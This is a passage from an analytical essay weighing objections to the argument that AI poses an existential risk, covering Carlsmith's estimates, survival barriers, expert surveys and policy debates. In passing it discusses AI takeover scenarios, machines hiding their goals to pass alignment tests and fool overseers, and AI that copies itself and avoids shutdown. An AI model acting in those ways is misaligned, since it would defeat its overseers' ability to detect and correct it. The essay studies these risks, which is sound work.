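The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. Executives were powerful in policy debates before anyone discussed extinction. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.

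They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. A person who reads that AI might escape control may start to wonder how AI is affecting job applications. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes the same point, though it admits that one worry sometimes draws attention away from another.

Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to stop a machine from seizing power, so a laboratory has to choose how much staff time to spend on it. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks, so independent evidence is useful.

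### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first complaint directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between the texts. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

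In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. Reading about extinction raised their view of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It had no consistent effect on their view of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms, compared with the control group | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
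|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four false positives on average even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Of the other five figures, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after correction, and it goes against the distraction argument. Hoes was not trying to help the people who give the warning, and called their scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

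This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people indifferent to present harms. But people can give every danger a high score on a rating scale, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. A few minutes' reading also differs from the weeks of coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. His announcement alone drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

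### Budgets and laws

Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence from government action. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems, which might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis that found that online searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still receiving funding.

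This shows that the warning did not push present harms off the agenda, at least until 2024. It doesn't show that those harms got as much money and attention as they would have without the warning. The British government's 2023 AI summit emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend that focus by pointing out that nobody accuses a climate summit of neglecting air pollution when it concentrates on global warming. That is a fair defence of one summit, but ministers hold few summits on AI, and discussing extinction left them less time for other subjects.

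The attention has also grown since then. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argued that politicians had "fallen over each other" to propose limits on AI research, and that the warnings distracted from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. It did not show that legislators had dropped any other bill to make room. Someone could check this against the AI bills in the United States, which a commentary that Marcus co-wrote for Fortune in May 2026 numbered at 1,200. The distraction argument now lacks evidence, but it would have some if the number of bills about present harms fell after September, or if fewer of them passed than before.

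People who want to alarm the public about AI have a practical reason to discuss nearer harms too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Their paper was written before autumn 2026, when a warning about extinction did get politicians to act.

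### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A company that says its product might end the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which investors may like to hear. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz said that for some people the warning might be, at least in part, a marketing strategy. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, writing in Zeteo the same month, asked why anyone should treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading.

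In his essay of 10 September, Marcus instead criticises constant talk of the end of the world, which he thinks has made things worse. He does not accuse Coxon of bad faith. He defends Coxon against smears and welcomes his posts for revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Marcus objects to the effect of the talk, which could benefit the companies even if everyone doing it is sincere.

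Ball blames the industry's framing of the debate. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, so successfully that the companies now seem to believe it themselves. On this account, people who debate whether the chance of extinction is 1 or 10 per cent concede too much, because both sides assume that those who build AI know best what it will do.

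Swoboda and colleagues answer that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because being deadly doesn't help sell cigarettes, while the abilities that would let an AI system take over a power grid could also let it do a great deal of paid work. They have a stronger argument that frightening people is risky for a company, because it invites regulation. They also mention whistleblowers who complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would have had little reason to prevent such reports.

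Many of the people who give the warning have no commercial interest in it. Good wrote in 1965, long before there was an industry to promote. Yudkowsky and Soares want the companies to stop building their main product. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, and in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade was "not unreasonable". Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. According to The Washington Times (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private. If he is right, some companies have been understating the danger.

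Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus for its sale of shares that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to reports cited by the Los Angeles Times. A prospectus is an unlikely place for an advertisement. But the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers tend to list everything.

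Companies also profit from reassurance. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, as saying that current problems deserve our full attention and that many predictions about AI are speculative. If a financial interest discredits Anthropic's warnings, it discredits Meta's reassurances too. It is better to discount both companies' testimony and look at the argument.

The critics' case is stronger against the promise of AGI than against the warning about it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the unprecedented investment in AGI to inflated promises that it will transform civilisation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is skewing debates about how AI affects society. Promoters and pessimists both say that strong AI is coming, which is premise 1 of the risk argument,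 but only the pessimists add that it may kill people.

People who think the warnings help the companies can still want strict rules for those companies. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and says that letting companies police themselves is not enough. Véliz compares the executives to the bankers of 2008, who took risks that mostly fell on other people. Coxon, whose forecast she rejects, made almost the same complaint when he accused the companies of gambling with our lives.

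### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the fear of strong AI grew out of a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to improve on human beings), Extropianism (an early, especially optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the hope for an intelligence explosion), cosmism (the spread of intelligence through space), Rationalism (the online movement that formed around Yudkowsky), Effective Altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the distant future). In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres argues that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and also inspire the people who want to stop it.

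Torres's case depends on "existential risk" including the permanent loss of humanity's future as well as extinction. For believers, that future may include colonising the universe and running computer simulations of happy people. Bostrom once estimated that there could be 10⁵⁸ such people. If each counts as much as a living person, then lowering the risk by one chance in 10⁴⁰ is worth as much as saving 10¹⁸ lives, millions of times the number of people who have ever lived, and almost any sacrifice would seem justified. Torres thinks the vision behind these numbers is narrow and Western, and that pursuing it would be catastrophic for most people.

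The obvious reply is that this attacks the source of the argument instead of the argument. None of the five premises mentions digital people or space. A 1 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone now alive would mean an expected loss of about 80 million lives, which people could care about without accepting longtermism. Torres accepts that people should care about extinction but rejects the warning on the separate ground that nobody has plausibly explained how a machine could kill everyone. The thesis also does little to explain why Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Torres describes as latecomers to the cause, support the warning.

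But the ideology does affect what people would give up to prevent a catastrophe. Torres cites a study in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills about five billion people and leaves about three billion alive. Suppose such a war were the only way to stop a machine that might kill all eight billion. Somebody who counts only the living should accept the war only if the chance of the machine killing everyone was above 62.5 per cent (five billion divided by eight billion). Somebody who also counts 10⁵⁸ future people would accept it at practically any chance, provided the survivors could rebuild. Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop the development of AGI, so Torres has reason to ask whose lives Yudkowsky is counting.

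Forecasters' backgrounds also affect how much we should trust them. If they share friends, employers and a vision of the future, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. But this is a reason to examine their reasoning more closely, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil did something like this when they looked for unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI.

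### Restriction or resilience

Some people who fear strong AI want governments to restrict who may build it, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor opposed this approach in their 2025 essay because they think such limits are hard to enforce as the knowledge spreads and the cost of a given ability falls. They also think that if the limits did work, a few companies would control the technology, and everyone would depend on those companies not to make a mistake or let a model be stolen. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. In computer security, for example, a government would make sure that defenders have good AI tools for finding bugs, instead of trying to keep those tools from every attacker.

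They also consider it too early for laws against superintelligence. According to the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, they argue that measures taken now would be aimed at the wrong targets. They have no such objection to laws about present harms such as deepfakes. For the longer term, they suggest more money for research on risks, early warning systems and more competition.

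Ohm likes the argument but finds these remedies too mild. He thinks AI will strengthen people who already have too much power. He says that if AGI did lead to runaway harm, the obvious reason would be that a few investors profit from it. His objection complicates the claim that restriction concentrates power. Training a leading model is so expensive that few organisations can do it even when no licence is required. Restrictions would mainly concentrate power over cheaper models, which universities and small firms can run themselves.

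The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience depends on surviving the first disaster. Suppose a society needs ten serious accidents to learn how to manage a technology, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being irreversible. The chance that at least one is irreversible is about 18 per cent. If the early accidents are small, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, that chance is close to zero, and learning from accidents is cheaper and fairer than a ban. Supporters of restriction also have to explain what happens if somebody breaks the rules, because a ban that fails once protects against an irreversible disaster no better than resilience does.

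Whether restriction is bad policy depends largely on whether the risk argument is sound. Giving a few companies a monopoly to prevent an imaginary danger would do great harm, though less than letting everybody build a machine the government could not stop. The two approaches are also less opposed than their supporters suggest, because early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better computer security would be useful under either.

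Another complaint is that policymakers shouldn't be thinking about AGI at all. In the Journal of Cyber Policy, Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech subtitled his paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". If AGI is an illusion, laws about it are a waste of time, but calling it one denies premise 1 and needs its own defence. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* relies on a weaker claim, that AGI is too poorly defined to be a useful goal. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 per cent of the experts preferred working on systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. People who fear strong AI would also welcome companies making that choice.

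### The argument from human frailty

Many critics say that the real danger is people. The Los Angeles Times maintains that the AI agents which "went rogue" in 2026 were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged them and then stopped paying attention. Swoboda and colleagues set out the general argument, which in outline runs:

1. AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
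2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The argument has considerable merit. An AI system can do serious harm by following a badly written instruction, and a politician can misuse such a system long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Training, supervision and liability reduce these dangers and would be worth having even if strong AI were never built.

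Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the first premise covers every case. Several groups of researchers, working separately and carefully, might each publish a harmless result, and those results might be dangerous when combined. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human frailty. But if every possible disaster counts as frailty because people built the machine, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Every plane crash is due to human frailty in this sense, yet investigators still have to find out whether the pilot was tired or a bolt was loose.

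The argument is useful only if its defender says which frailties matter most. For strong AI, that means asking what a careless company could release and what the machine might do next, which is the kind of research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the earlier steps unless somebody shows that people lack the resources to work on both carelessness and takeover scenarios.

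There may also be limits to how far people can overcome their frailties. Hinton and LeCun, both pioneers of the field, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, relying on everybody else's good judgement would be unwise, and a ban or strict limit might be safer than a plan that needs people to be careful every time.

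## How much risk is left after the objections?

Most of the objections make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, and nobody knows how much risk remains. Serious estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity run from about one in a thousand to one in two or higher. People who calculate the risk in almost the same way can get very different results because they disagree about which numbers to use.

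### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He considered machines that plan ahead, understand how power over people would help them, and outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

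| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such machines | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Machines that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than machines that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some machines will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
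| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith published this figure in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

A good objection lowers one of the six numbers. Someone impressed by the case for control might cut the fifth from 40 per cent to 10, which brings the total down to 1.3 per cent. To bring the total below one in 10,000 by changing only the fifth number, they would need a much better argument, one that justified putting it below 0.1 per cent.

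Events since 2021 have mostly made the first two premises more likely, because companies now compete to sell agents that plan ahead. If both premises were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same, the total would be about 10 per cent. The main remaining uncertainties are whether developers can align these machines and whether people can correct their failures in time.

### Too many steps, or only guesses?

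Yudkowsky has complained that splitting a prediction into many stages makes it look less likely than it is, and Carlsmith takes the problem seriously. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent will get at most 26 per cent from six premises and 11 per cent from ten, even if every premise is practically certain. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. If machines had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, we would have learned a lot about how hard they are to control and should be more worried about the next step than we are today.

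The conclusion could also be true if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous machine out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

He checked his result by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. The number of premises is also a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently, with a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

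The opposite complaint is that the numbers are guesses, and Carlsmith largely agrees. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also worries that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already share his concern, and that visions of the future this specific are usually wrong. These are good reasons not to rely on the figure of 5 per cent, but they don't justify replacing it with zero, because a guess can be too low as easily as too high.

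### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead what could save us. They describe four barriers, and humanity survives if any one of them holds:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** People ban research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us.
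- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

If each barrier has a probability s of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is (1 − s)⁴.

| Chance that each barrier holds | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 66% |

The four numbers don't have to be equal. Someone who puts most faith in alignment might give the barriers 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which would leave a risk of about 22 per cent.

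Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a sceptic has to be very confident to think the risk is small. If you are 80 per cent sure that one of the two plateaus will hold, you can put the risk below 5 per cent only if you are also more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would save us if neither did. They doubt that such confidence is justified. A ban, for instance, requires rivals to stop even though each would gain by continuing, and oversight depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail.

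Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They consider a few thousand years, during which small risks can add up, while his estimate only runs to 2070. They also count near-extinction as a failure to survive, along with a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices.

They say their approach shifts the burden of proof, because sceptics now have to explain how humanity will survive. But they calculate the risk as Carlsmith does, by multiplying the chances that one thing after another goes wrong. A fifth barrier with an even chance of holding would halve the risk, just as a seventh premise would lower Carlsmith's estimate. Both sides have to justify their estimates, sceptics when they trust a barrier and pessimists when they give every barrier one chance in ten of holding.

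### Barriers that fail together

The multiplication works only if the probability for each barrier is estimated assuming that the earlier ones have failed. Estimating each barrier on its own is an easy mistake, and it can change the answer enormously.

Suppose an optimist, who gives each of four barriers a 90 per cent chance of holding, and a pessimist, who gives each 10 per cent, are equally likely to be right. The risk that all four barriers fail is then the average of the optimist's 0.01 per cent and the pessimist's 66 per cent, which is about 33 per cent. Each barrier considered alone has an even chance of failing, but multiplying those four chances gives only 6.25 per cent. That figure is too low because if the first barrier fails, that is evidence that the pessimist is right, so the others will probably fail too.

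Real barriers could fail together for similar reasons. A machine that is good at hiding its goals might both pass its alignment tests and fool its overseers. A company that rushes training may well neglect monitoring too. Alignment and security both failed in the Hugging Face incident.

A failure can also strengthen another barrier. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban, and they point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. They suggest that preventing a moderate accident could be harmful in the long run if the accident would have persuaded people to stop before a much worse one. They don't recommend letting accidents happen in general, but they want safety researchers to use those that do happen to build support for a ban. The break-ins of 2026 led OpenAI to pause some of its training, but only briefly, far short of the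 lasting ban Cappelen and colleagues have in mind.

### What AI researchers believe

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about these risks since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about a tenth replied. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was about 18 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

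The question doesn't separate extinction from loss of power, so these figures are not estimates of extinction alone. The wording of such questions can also change the answers a great deal. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, which seems to be nearly the same question, the date was 2098. Since the wording shifted their forecasts by 56 years, respondents probably don't have firm views about extinction either.

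Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the previous survey framed its extinction question. Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimated how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts reported that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring given the low response rate, but worried researchers could still have been more willing to answer than unworried ones in the same group.

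Portfolio also mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. The two results are compatible, since they come from different samples and a person can take a danger seriously without thinking about it every day. But a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be a far greater danger than most things people worry about, which suggests that many researchers who give that number don't hold it very firmly.

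The researchers who gave these estimates disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one and 34 per cent a slower one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The change may reflect the events of 2026, though the surveys asked different questions.

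For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts what they knew about the arguments. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Some experts may therefore reject an argument they have never seen. But worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

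Many of the most alarming estimates come from people inside the AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

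The 10 per cent figure now appears so often that its repetition is weak evidence for it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and concluded that their answers probably echo published surveys. People can also repeat a familiar number. Hinton, who called 10 per cent not unreasonable, also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

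### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from both sides of the debate to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants were AI experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After long discussion, neither group had moved substantially towards the other. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

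The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. The sceptics expected the world to change more slowly, and they wanted stronger evidence before predicting something unprecedented this century. The study was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is.

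### Can such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. A probability can be supported by past cases, as when an insurer counts car crashes, or by known laws, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, and nobody has a tested theory of how one would happen. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a number gives it false authority. They add that a democratic government needs reasons that citizens can examine before it restricts what people do.

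A forecaster's good record is weak evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. Forecasting tournaments often use a score that penalises the square of the error. If an event has a true chance of 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the estimate is ten times too high, but the error adds only about 0.00008 to the average penalty. Saying 59 per cent when the true chance is 50 adds a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still score well.

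A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal attacks the habit of quoting a "p(doom)", the popular name for the probability of catastrophe, and calls for a closer look at the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind the figures. It criticizes the RAND researchers for doubting that there are enough nuclear warheads to kill everyone while taking seriously the idea that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to do so. An AI that could take over that much industry could presumably make more warheads too.

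The inconsistency is worth pointing out, but correcting it doesn't necessarily lower the risk. Either both plans are too hard to hide, or nuclear extinction is more plausible than RAND thought. The essay's more persuasive argument is that extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable.

The main reply to these critics is that governments can't avoid the question. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody makes a forecast. Suppose a safety rule costs $8 billion and would cut the chance of everyone dying by a tenth. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost as long as that chance is above one in 100,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is in effect betting that the chance is lower.

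This shows that a judgement is unavoidable, but not that the published estimates are any good, though they may not need to be. Both 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent are far above one in 100,000, so both sides in the institute's study should accept the rule if it works. A ban that cost 20 trillion dollars and halved the risk would be worth it only if the risk was above 0.5 per cent, so the two sides would disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor can also reply that the effects of a ban are as hard to estimate as the risk itself. They prefer measures that would help whatever the probability, which makes sense when the measures are cheap but can't settle whether to adopt an expensive one.

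### What the camps already agree on

Sceptics and alignment researchers differ less than the percentages suggest, because the researchers already grant part of many objections.

| Objection | Premise denied | What follows for safety work | What alignment researchers already concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI is impossible or far off | 1: people will build it | Concentrate on existing systems | Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that it would not be feasible by 2070 |
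| Its power will be limited | 2: it will gain decisive power | Restrict what machines can reach and make society more resilient | Carlsmith's argument does not need an intelligence explosion |
| It will be a tool | 3: it will pursue goals | Guard against misuse and careless use | Carlsmith allowed that machines which plan ahead might not be needed for most work |
| Its goals will be harmless | 4: its goals will conflict with ours | Study how training shapes goals | Turner no longer uses his theorem to predict what trained systems will do |
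| People can control it | 5: people will fail to stop it | Improve monitoring and make companies liable | Carlsmith expects tests to reveal many problems, unless a machine deceives its testers |
| It could not kill everyone | None, only the further step to extinction | Prepare for lesser disasters and loss of control | Carlsmith's argument concerns loss of power, which people might survive |
| The warning is a distraction | None | Put more effort into present harms | Carlsmith does not claim that this risk matters more than other problems |
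| Nobody can make it safe | None | Ban it | Soares and colleagues found no complete solution to corrigibility |

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nevertheless, in November 2025 they and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk Magazine (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AI arrives, and that strong AI would not be one if it were built and deployed soon. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be open about their work and submit to audits. They want governments to watch for any secret attempt to set off an intelligence explosion.

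The two sides still disagree about how fast AI will change the world and how likely a catastrophe is, but they signed the same list of precautions.
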